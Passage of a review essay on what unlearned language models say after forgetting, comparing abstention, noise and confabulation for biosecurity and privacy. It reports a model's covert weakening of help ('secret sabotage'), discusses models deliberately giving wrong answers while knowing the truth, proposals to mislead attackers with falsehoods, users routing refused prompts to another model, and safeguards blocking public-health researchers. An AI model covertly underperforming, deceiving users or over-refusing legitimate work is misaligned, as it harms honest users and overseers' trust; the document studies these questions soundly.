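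Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. For a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The method can also raise false alarms. When a model gave some answers as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

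Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. This exclusion matters for unlearning because semantic entropy should catch a model that AltPO has taught several invented birthplaces, but it will be as low for a model that repeats a single taught falsehood as it is for a well-known fact.

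Semantic entropy is also low when the model abstains every time. It would probably be high for noise, because meaningless strings don't imply one another. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors that includes semantic entropy, discards empty samples before grouping the rest, but this wouldn't remove a row of asterisks. The score could therefore fail to distinguish noise from varied confabulations.

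Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on ordinary models, and published uses of it on unlearned models are hard to find. Gu and colleagues' first-token entropy is related, but it measures how a model spreads probability over tokens, not meanings.

Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. Gu and colleagues showed models their earlier choice on a multiple-choice question and asked them to choose again. The original Zephyr-7B kept its choice 87% of the time, compared with 31% for a version trained with ReVa alone. Both scored 64.7% on WMDP-Bio, so the ReVa version had become less consistent without losing the knowledge.

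A model that knew the answers and deliberately gave wrong ones could also appear ignorant. Farquhar and colleagues say that models lying in pursuit of a reward show a similar symptom with a different cause, which their method doesn't address. On a four-option test, a model that always avoided the right answer would score far below 25%, which would reveal that it knew the answers. One that ignored its knowledge and chose at random would score the same as a model that was guessing.

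### Comparison with a retrained reference

Yoon and colleagues examined which benchmarks compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. TOFU does, but RWKU and WMDP use no retrained model. MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books, makes the comparison for privacy leaks, but it scores lower overlap with the original text as better regardless of what a retrained model would score. Some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model, so a model can score well just by refusing to answer.

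TOFU's forget quality is computed from the truth ratio, which compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with the probabilities of several incorrect ones. These answers are all written in advance, so the test doesn't examine the text a model generates, and a model unlearned with NPO could pass while writing mostly nonsense.

Dorna and colleagues tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on facts about the forgotten TOFU authors and 30 versions without those facts, then checked how well each of 12 measures told the two groups apart. They also retaught the facts to unlearned models and to the retrained reference. If an unlearned model has lost the facts, its score should rise no faster than the reference's. They express this as

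$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{\Delta m_{\mathrm{ret}}}{\Delta m_{\mathrm{unl}}},\,1\right)$$

where $\Delta m_{\mathrm{ret}}$ and $\Delta m_{\mathrm{unl}}$ are the changes in a measure for the retrained and the unlearned model. If the reference gains 10 points and the unlearned model 25, $R$ is 0.4, which suggests that the measure had missed knowledge still in the unlearned model. The table gives the results for four measures. In the first column of figures, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

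| Measure | Separates models with and without the facts | Holds up after reteaching ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength, which depends on how much of the old answer a model must see before it completes the rest, did best overall. The truth ratio best separated the two groups, but it missed much of what the reteaching revealed. A high figure in the first column is also weak evidence about masked knowledge, because Dorna and colleagues had taught the facts to those 30 models directly and not trained them to hide anything.

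Comparison with the retrained model also shows when a method has pushed forgetting too far. On Dorna and colleagues' combined score for forgetting, where higher means less knowledge, the retrained model got 0.31 and GradDiff got 0.97. A test that only rewards more forgetting would rank GradDiff first. But GradDiff's privacy score, which depends on how closely it resembles the retrained model, was only 0.003. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores, so it deserves less weight than the large gap between GradDiff and the retrained model.

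Researchers still can't tell from a mismatch with the reference what kind of answer a model is giving, and they rarely have a reference for a field such as biology.

### Which outcomes each test separates

In the table below, "partly" means a test separates the two outcomes only in some cases. The last column is about what the model knows, whatever kind of answer the model gives.

| Test | Abstention from confabulation | Noise from confabulation | Abstention from noise | Absent from residual knowledge |
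|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio score, four options | No | No | No | Partly: finds knowledge behind refusals |
| Corrected WMDP-Bio subsets | No | No | No | Partly: with fewer shortcuts |
| "I don't know" option with its control | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Refusal classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two-round refusal rate | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gibberish classifier | No | Yes | Yes | No |
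| Forget Utility | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entailment with the true answer | No | No | No | Partly: only what the reply reveals |
| Separate scores for fluency, hallucination and correctness | Probably | Yes | Yes | Partly: only what the reply reveals |
| Semantic entropy | Partly: misses repeated inventions | No | Probably | No |
| TOFU's forget quality | No | No | No | Partly: needs a retrained model |
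| Questions about connected facts | No | No | No | Partly: shows what a reader could infer |
| Further training on unrelated text, beside a filtered model | No | No | No | Yes, if the scores recover |

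## Which outcome is safer for biosecurity

A false answer about hazardous biology could lead an attacker to try a method that fails, but it could also lead a doctor to make a mistake. Its effect on safety depends on whether the user is a malicious novice with little laboratory experience, a malicious expert, or a legitimate scientist, clinician or biosafety officer. It also depends on whether the model still holds the knowledge, since an attacker who bypasses an abstention or a false answer may obtain the correct one.

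### Trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with "dual-use" biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices tried to solve difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet alone. The share of correct answers was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

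According to an automated analysis of participants' written responses, 83% of those with models tried to verify the output, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. These percentages are rough, because the same analysis recorded refusals by a language model for 22% of participants who didn't have one. Participants were also overconfident, and those with models scored only about 45% on average when they reported being 100% sure.

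*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked without guidance on five tasks for eight weeks. Of these, 77 had leading models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off. Four participants with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

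The laboratory trial also gives some idea of what wrong answers do. In one of the harder tasks, the models often got details wrong. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but chose the right ones about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer, while experts can catch it. The errors probably reduced the benefit participants got from the models. But they didn't leave these participants behind the internet-only group, and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of those with models succeeded. They could also search the web, and the models were right about much else. A model that confabulated about the whole subject might have held them back more.

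An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet. None of these designs gives one group false answers and another refusals, so they can't show which would stop a novice sooner.

### The case for misleading an attacker

Zhang and colleagues still argue for false answers, writing that refusals are "often less effective than providing plausible but incorrect or misleading information". A refusal is easy to recognise as a safeguard, so a determined user looks for another route, whereas a false answer can waste the user's effort while making them more confident. The paper presents this as an observation, but the trial never compared refusals with false answers, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis.

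Parts of the argument have some support. The overconfidence in the trial suggests that many novices would believe a plausible falsehood. In at least one reported case, a refusal only sent the user to another AI model, which a false answer would not have done. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic refused to help with a grant proposal that it considered dangerous, and later found that the researchers were using an outside platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another model.

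How much time a false answer wastes depends on the error. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to spot common failures, but years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. So a false detail might make no difference, or it might delay a novice for a long time. When a model confabulates after RMU, nobody has chosen the errors, so a developer can't count on them to cause long delays.

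People also disagree about how much a model's answers matter. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes the sceptical view that chatbots only repeat what is already on the internet, and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on expertise. If the sceptics are right, neither refusals nor falsehoods prevent much harm. Withholding information matters more if Jia and colleagues are right that inexperience is a weak barrier, and so does the choice between refusing and answering falsely.

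### Who else gets the false answer

A malicious expert can check an answer against the literature or their own knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues produced false biology papers for training, they asked for one version whose errors wouldn't be conspicuous to non-experts, which is much easier than fooling a specialist. Zhang and colleagues say, however, that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what language models can do. If experts can't spot the falsehoods either, a malicious expert is more likely to be deceived, but an honest expert is just as likely to be.

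Novices can also check an answer by asking a second model. A false answer adds little protection if another model gives the right one, and the trial suggests that most users would at least try to compare. Users can get around a refusal in the same way. False answers therefore add protection mostly against people who don't check or who check badly. That group may well be large, but it is probably not the most dangerous one.

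False answers can also cause accidents. If a model invents a safety precaution or leaves out a real one, someone who follows its advice may injure themselves or bystanders, whether they are a malicious user or a careful student. This argument is strong, but it rests on reasoning rather than on any recorded accident.

False answers would mostly mislead legitimate users, because there are so many more of them. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, states that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate. Suppose that one in every 10,000 people who ask about a dual-use subject is malicious. False answers would then mislead 9,999 honest people for each attacker they might delay. The true ratio is unknown, and preventing one attack could outweigh a great many mistakes. But false answers would certainly mislead honest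 users, and whether they would delay an attacker is speculative. A clinician asking about a drug that regulators once approved might receive an error like Gu and colleagues' energy supplement answer.

A policy of deceiving users also affects their trust in everything else the model says. A similar case arose in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable gave deliberately weakened help, without telling the user, when it detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company, protested publicly, and one policy expert called the measure "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised, said it had made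 "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that it would make the restriction visible.

That case concerned AI development, and the answers were weakened, not necessarily false. Fable's biology restrictions were visible from the start. Still, if a hidden limit on so little traffic caused this reaction, a developer who secretly gave false medical or biological information could expect a worse one. Deception also works only while attackers don't know about it, but leading developers publish documents that describe their safeguards. A developer would have to omit the deception from those documents or disclose it to the attackers it was meant to fool.

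Developers' stated policies discourage deliberate falsehoods. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution, its guidance on how the model should behave, that it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Researchers have tried training models on false biology, but public proposals from developers to deploy such a model are hard to find.

### What an abstention gives away

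Abstention can also leak information, because a refusal marks the subject as sensitive. A novice who doesn't know which part of a plan matters could learn something from where the refusals begin. If the model also declines many harmless questions near the boundary, the novice can infer little from a single refusal, but legitimate users lose those harmless answers.

More seriously, an abstention can hide knowledge that the model retains. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90% of participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to stop people without specialist training. It doesn't show that 90% got past a refusal, because some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

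The table compares the outcomes by user. The first three rows assume that the knowledge is gone.

| Outcome | Malicious novice | Malicious expert | Legitimate professional | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Gets no help; may try another source | Loses little time | Loses help, but knows to look elsewhere | One reported case of users switching models |
| Noise | Gets no help; can see that the model has failed | Loses little time | Loses help, and may stop using the model | Argument only |
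| Confabulation | May lose time or have an accident | Can probably catch many errors | May act on a falsehood | Indirect: novices were overconfident in a trial |
| Masked knowledge | May get the answer if the safeguard fails | Better able to get round the safeguard | Loses help that the model could have given | Experiments in which hidden answers returned |

Noise is much like abstention for an attacker, because neither gives them anything to act on. For everyone else, noise is worse than abstention, since a row of asterisks doesn't explain what happened and the methods that produce it often damage the model's other abilities. Confabulation is the only one of the three outcomes that could leave an attacker worse off than no answer, but it is also the only one likely to harm an honest user directly.

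Once unlearning has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, abstaining is a better default than confabulating. Legitimate users can see when the model abstains and work around it, whereas the benefit of misleading attackers is unproven and smaller for more skilled attackers. But a model that confabulates because it lacks the knowledge may still be safer against an attacker than one that has the knowledge and declines to share it.

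### Hosted models

Most leading models run on their developers' computers, and users never get the weights. The developer can inspect each question and answer and block either, so the model's own response is only one layer of protection.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how smaller AI systems check requests to Claude Fable 5 for biology. When one of them detects a restricted request, it sends the question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user sees that this has happened. The user may still get a genuine answer from the weaker model. Unlearning doesn't offer this option, because it changes the one model that everybody uses.

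Anthropic acknowledges that the restrictions hurt legitimate users. It launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with harmless requests. An August 2026 update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly benefiting people with everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Earlier restrictions also hindered public health work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

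Developers can reduce these drawbacks by giving different users different access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that only verified users should receive dual-use answers, because the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark similarly divides its 542 expert-written prompts into 249 that a model should refuse for everybody, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use that model for biology research. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report whose lead author also recommends tiers of access, in this case to the biological data that would be easiest to misuse.

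Vetting can establish that someone is a scientist, but not what they intend to do. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Anthropic as saying that the people in its case studies were "working scientists" and that it did not assert that they intended harm. A malicious expert is therefore the hardest user to stop by any method. Giving false answers doesn't solve this problem, because the developer would still have to decide whom to deceive.

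Tiered access also weakens the case for removing knowledge from a hosted model, because removal takes it from verified scientists too. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter the training data and then let the model consult a database of dual-use documents only when it is working for a trusted user. Their filtered models did well on multiple-choice questions when given the relevant passage, which suggests the idea is workable, although professional research is much harder than answering such questions.

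There is still a reason to remove hazardous knowledge from hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to stop many attacks but not all, and a model without the knowledge has less to reveal when an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, describe their filtering experiments as part of the company's effort to limit the spread of weapons knowledge, and say it can be difficult to remove that knowledge after training without impairing other abilities. By mid-2025 several other developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had measured success.

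### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone can run the model without the developer's classifiers or train it further. In a blog post about their work, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

Residual knowledge matters most in open models because users can change the weights, including those that produce a learned refusal or false answer. If the correct answer is still recoverable, the model's first answer hardly matters to a malicious expert with some skill in machine learning. A malicious novice may not be able to recover it alone, but can download a version that someone else has already altered.

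Filtering is the stronger safeguard here because it leaves less to recover. But the UK AI Security Institute assessed it as a safeguard for open protein models and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Open models also refuse less. SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers and found that refusal rates on dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The most cautious open model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest answer rate was 75%, so a model can refuse dangerous questions without refusing biology in general.

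These refusal rates are an incomplete measure of danger, because BioTIER doesn't yet assess answer quality. A model that responds to a dangerous prompt with a useless fabrication gets the same mark as one that gives correct instructions. SecureBio plans to add a measure of quality. Without it, an open model would score poorly if its developer had removed the hazardous knowledge but hadn't trained it to abstain, even though it might be fairly safe.

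### When the model can search

Many AI assistants can search the web, which reduces the value of removing a fact because the model can look it up. Search also weakens any protection that false answers provide, since a model that would have confabulated may find the correct information instead. Removal keeps most of its value for knowledge that is hard to find, such as an obscure experimental detail.

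O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have used the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. Zhang and colleagues' results weaken this argument. Their control group had the whole internet and still got only about 5% of the answers right, roughly a third of what people with models achieved. Some of the models' advantage may have come from knowledge stored in their weights, and some from their skill at finding, reading and combining public sources, which removing particular facts would leave largely intact. The trial can't separate the two because it used ordinary models with all their knowledge. Repeating it with a filtered model and a search tool would show how much protection removal gives once a model can look things up.

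## Which outcome is safer for privacy

While a false answer about biology mainly endangers the people who rely on it, a false answer about a private person also harms that person, who may never learn that anybody asked. Unlearning replaces one harm with another if the model forgets someone's address but invents a criminal record for him.

### False stories about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the reply gave his full name, and some of its details resembled his real life.

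The accurate details made the invention more credible. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes Holmen's worry that people think "there is no smoke without fire". It also describes a longtime court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered.

No developer had tried to remove either man from the model, so these were ordinary confabulations, but unlearning could produce the same kind of error. If it removed the fact that the journalist reported on trials but left his name associated with the crimes, the model could generate the same false story. The victim would also struggle to correct it. Few public sources describe a private person, so a reader has little to check the claim against, and Yuan and colleagues warned that a correction may mean publishing the facts the person wanted removed.

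### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and whoever processes it must take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that a company relied on. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that breaches of the GDPR can cost a company up to 4% of its global annual turnover.

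A company can comply easily when the data is a row in a database, but a language model has no such row. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI that involve this problem. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for noyb's co-founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date but, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, offered to block the data on certain prompts, such as his name. noyb also objected that OpenAI had not properly answered his request to see the data it held about him. According to datenschutz notizen, OpenAI's answer covered only his account.

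In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority on Holmen's behalf that the false story broke the accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results. ChatGPT no longer tells the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. Web search may have changed only what users see. If the weights are the same, the model could still invent something about him when it answers without searching.

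Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. In November 2026 noyb still listed Holmen's case as pending, twenty months after filing it. noyb's page for the birth-date complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, showed that case as pending in late 2025.

Regulators have therefore given general guidance but no ruling in either case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT that reported in May 2024. It concluded that warning users about made-up text helps with transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. In December 2024 the Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the law can apply to the model itself as well as to its answers.

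It is less certain that the law covers every invented statement. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that test, a confabulation would almost certainly count because it reads like a statement of fact, while a row of asterisks next to somebody's name would hardly count.

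This creates a problem for the retraining standard. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the Board's anonymisation guidelines, says that a developer who adjusts a model instead of retraining it must show by testing that the record no longer influences the model. But the retrained model on TOFU hallucinated on about three-quarters of the questions about forgotten authors. A company could imitate retraining perfectly, satisfy the erasure request, and then face an accuracy complaint from the same person.

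### Models that forget a face

That problem can be avoided, because a model that doesn't know someone doesn't have to invent an answer. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) show this in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*. They studied models that take a picture and a question and answer in text. They first asked LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, an open model of this kind, for specific information about the people in a set of celebrity photographs.

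When the model recognised someone, such as Angelina Jolie, it gave a name, a profession and a list of films. When it didn't, it described what it could see, in one case a middle-aged man with short, styled hair in front of a red background. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they contained the right name. Those that did averaged 4.04 proper nouns and 0.68 colour words, while the rest averaged 0.05 proper nouns and 2.72 colour words.

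The second group would include any answer that gave a wrong name. An average of 0.05 proper nouns per answer means that at most one in twenty answers named a person or place, so the model very rarely invented an identity. Unlike TOFU's retrained models, it had another default behavior to use instead.

They then picked 25 celebrities whom the models recognised, and made LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and its sibling LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna forget 5, 10 or 20 of them. They compared gradient ascent and NPO with three methods that supply a new answer. RANDOM trains the model on answers that belong to other people, and REJECT trains it to refuse. The researchers' own method, PUBG, trains it to describe the picture:

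$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PUBG}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid I, q) - \log p_\theta(o^{*} \mid I, q)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $q$ is the question, $r$ is an answer full of personal details, and $o^{*}$ is a plain description of the scene. Training makes $r$ less probable and $o^{*}$ more probable. The design resembles AltPO's, except that the replacement answer is true. The researchers generated the descriptions by instructing the original model to mention only what was visible.

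A program checked for disclosure by comparing each answer with the Wikipedia summary of the person in the picture and with summaries of other celebrities. The model passed if at least one of the other summaries matched the answer just as well. With ten people forgotten, every method passed every time, both on the photographs used in training and on new ones. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also rated the answers from 1 to 5, and every method got the best rating for privacy. The table shows how much the answers differed. Its ratings are for the training photographs, and 5 is the most informative or the most hallucinated.

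| Method | Answer to a photograph of Rihanna | Informativeness (Mistral) | Hallucination (Mistral) | Hallucination (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Names her and describes her career | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Gradient ascent | The word "known", over and over | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO | An empty string | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| RANDOM | Identifies her as Donald Trump | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
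| REJECT | "I'm not the best source for that information." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PUBG | Describes dark, wavy hair and natural make-up | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A false identity therefore counts as a perfect result on the disclosure measure. The answer about Donald Trump passes because it contains nothing from Rihanna's biography, even though it attaches one real person's life to another's face. This error is absurd when it involves a celebrity, but attaching a stranger's criminal record to a private person would be another case like Holmen's.

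REJECT avoided falsehoods but also refused questions about the celebrities it was meant to remember. On the Mistral model, its informativeness about them fell from 3.87 to 1.00, while PUBG scored 4.40. NPO's hallucination rating on the Vicuna model varied erratically, from 3.4 with ten people to forget to 1.0 with five or twenty, so the empty string in the example does not reliably predict its other responses.

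PUBG also had a few privacy failures, although Kim and colleagues state that privacy was always preserved. On new photographs, the Mistral model failed the disclosure test for one person in five when it had to forget five people, and for one in twenty when it had to forget twenty.

A bigger weakness is that the test does not measure what the model still knows. The original model, with all its knowledge intact, got perfect privacy scores once the researchers told it to describe only what it saw. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) asked such models about people in both directions. It found that after one unlearning method, a model might fail to give a person's attribute but still name the person when given the attribute, and that reducing one privacy risk could increase another. Kim and colleagues would miss this because they asked only one open question about each photograph.

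Photographs are also an easy case, because the model can always describe something true about them. A typed question about a private person gives the model only a name, so the equivalent answer would be that it doesn't recognise the name. Gemma 2 could already give that answer for athletes who don't exist.

### How an answer can reveal a deletion

Someone who asks a company to delete their data may also want to keep the request private. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) observes that a visible deletion is evidence both that the data was in the model and that the person asked for its removal.

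A model's refusal to answer can reveal the information its developer tried to remove. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical assistant trained to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only questions about that link, the refusal discloses it. The paper's experiments show that an outsider who sees only a model's answers can use conspicuous refusals to work out whom the developer removed. The block that OpenAI offered to put on Schrems's name carries a similar risk, because refusing to discuss only him would draw attention to him.

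Noise reveals a deletion even more clearly. If a model writes fluently about 180 authors and produces word fragments about the other 20, anyone can see which 20 it was made to forget. In 2024, Mekala and colleagues measured this on TOFU by comparing the gibberish scores of answers from the unlearned and retrained models. As with forget quality, a p-value above 0.05 counts as a match.

| Method | 10% of authors forgotten | 5% | 1% |
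|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.44 |
| IdkPO (trained towards refusals) | 0.0 | $6.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| AltPO (trained towards invented answers) | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

AltPO was statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model on every split, while NPO failed that test by a wide margin on the largest. NPO passed on the smallest split, but that result deserves little weight because the split has only 40 questions, compared with 400 on the largest, and a small sample makes differences harder to detect. The refusal-trained model failed even on the smallest split. All its answers there were sensible, so gibberish can't be the reason. It probably failed because stock refusals get different scores from ordinary sentences.

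A p-value of 0.92 shows only that the answers looked equally clean, so there could still be other signs of deletion. An outsider also has no retrained model to compare against, so they have to judge whether the answers about one person look odd next to those about everybody else.

Later studies tried to detect unlearning more directly. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained simple classifiers to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, and did better on larger models. This alone poses little risk to a person who wants a deletion kept quiet, because a company could announce that it uses unlearning without exposing anyone. The danger is that someone could find out which records it removed, and the slides for the study report that a model's outputs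 can show this too.

How easily an outsider can identify what a model has forgotten depends on the model's answers and on access to its weights. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) examined 258 unlearned models and identified forgotten items with up to 99% accuracy. An earlier version, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), makes clear that this figure requires the model's weights. When GPT-4 saw only the answers to five questions and had to pick the forgotten one, it was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Chance could easily explain that difference.

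The researchers attribute this to the models still giving plausible answers. Most of these models had to forget only one question and answer, a much easier task than forgetting 20 authors, where NPO broke down. So a plausible answer seems to hide a deletion quite well when the model is hosted, but hardly at all when its weights are public. Mou and colleagues suggest that training on plausible alternatives might hide deletions better, though they did not test this.

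### Proof for the person, silence for everyone else

The person who made the request has the opposite interest from an outsider, because they want evidence that the company complied. Tiwary and colleagues argue that the company can provide it, since it alone has the model from before the deletion. For each answer it can calculate

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

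where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta_u$ the unlearned one, and $A$ the set of tokens in the answer $y$. If the original gave each token of somebody's address a probability of 50% and the new model gives it 5%, $G$ is about 2.3. For retained facts it should stay near zero. A company can show that the two groups separate, and an outsider who can only question the new model can't do the same calculation.

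They tested eleven methods on TOFU for four qualities: forgetting, keeping other knowledge, separating the two groups in this way, and not revealing the deletion to outsiders. No method had all four. RMU and DPO both revealed the deletion. NPO did not, but it had badly damaged the model's answers about retained authors, and if a model answers badly about everybody, the people it was meant to forget no longer stand out. The NPO result doesn't necessarily contradict Mekala and colleagues' result, which was based on a different measure.

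Tiwary and colleagues' remedy improves most of these scores, but it is awkward for anyone with a legal right to erasure because the company has to keep running the model that learned the person's data. The deployed system drafts its answers with that original model, then discards drafts that the calculation above would flag. This masks the knowledge without removing it, and the evidence the company gives the person describes a second model, not the one that writes the answers.

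Even a real deletion can shift the risk to other records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* describes an experiment that removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the model from scratch. Records that had been safe then became exposed to the same kind of test. With two recent unlearning methods, leakage rose for more than half of the remaining records.

### When the best disguise is a falsehood

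AltPO hid the deletion best in Mekala and colleagues' comparison, by training the model to give false answers about the people whose data it was meant to unlearn. Those people were fictional. If they had been real, the company would have trained its model to make convincing but inaccurate statements about people who had asked for their data to be deleted. The false story about Holmen was an accident, but a developer that uses invented answers on purpose would find it harder to argue that it had taken every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate.

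Some invented answers may be harmless. A wrong birthplace is less serious than a false murder conviction, and a developer can read the substitute answers before training on them. But the developer can't read everything the model will later write, and Ye and colleagues found that AltPO made a model hallucinate more about unrelated subjects, which could include other people. Schrems's complaint also shows that a wrong date of birth can be enough to start a case.

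For most people, then, a plain abstention is safer than a fabrication, because a false story usually harms them more than the disclosure that somebody once requested a deletion. The patient in Au and colleagues' example is an exception. The refusal reveals the patient's diagnosis, so a vague or wrong answer might protect them better.

The conflict is sharpest in models that answer every question. If a model guesses about every stranger, "I don't know" stands out, and only another guess would look normal. But if a model regularly says that it doesn't recognise a private person's name, the same reply about someone it has forgotten is true, doesn't reveal the deletion, and matches what the retrained version of that model would say. A developer can therefore ease the conflict before any deletion request arrives by training the model to say when it doesn't know who someone is. Kim and colleagues'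 model already did something like this with faces it didn't know.

A reply of "I don't know" won't hide unlearning when the person is famous. If that is a leading model's reply to a question about who Rihanna is, users will guess that the information was removed, however the reply is worded. Private people have more to gain from such replies, since nobody expects a chatbot to have information about them.
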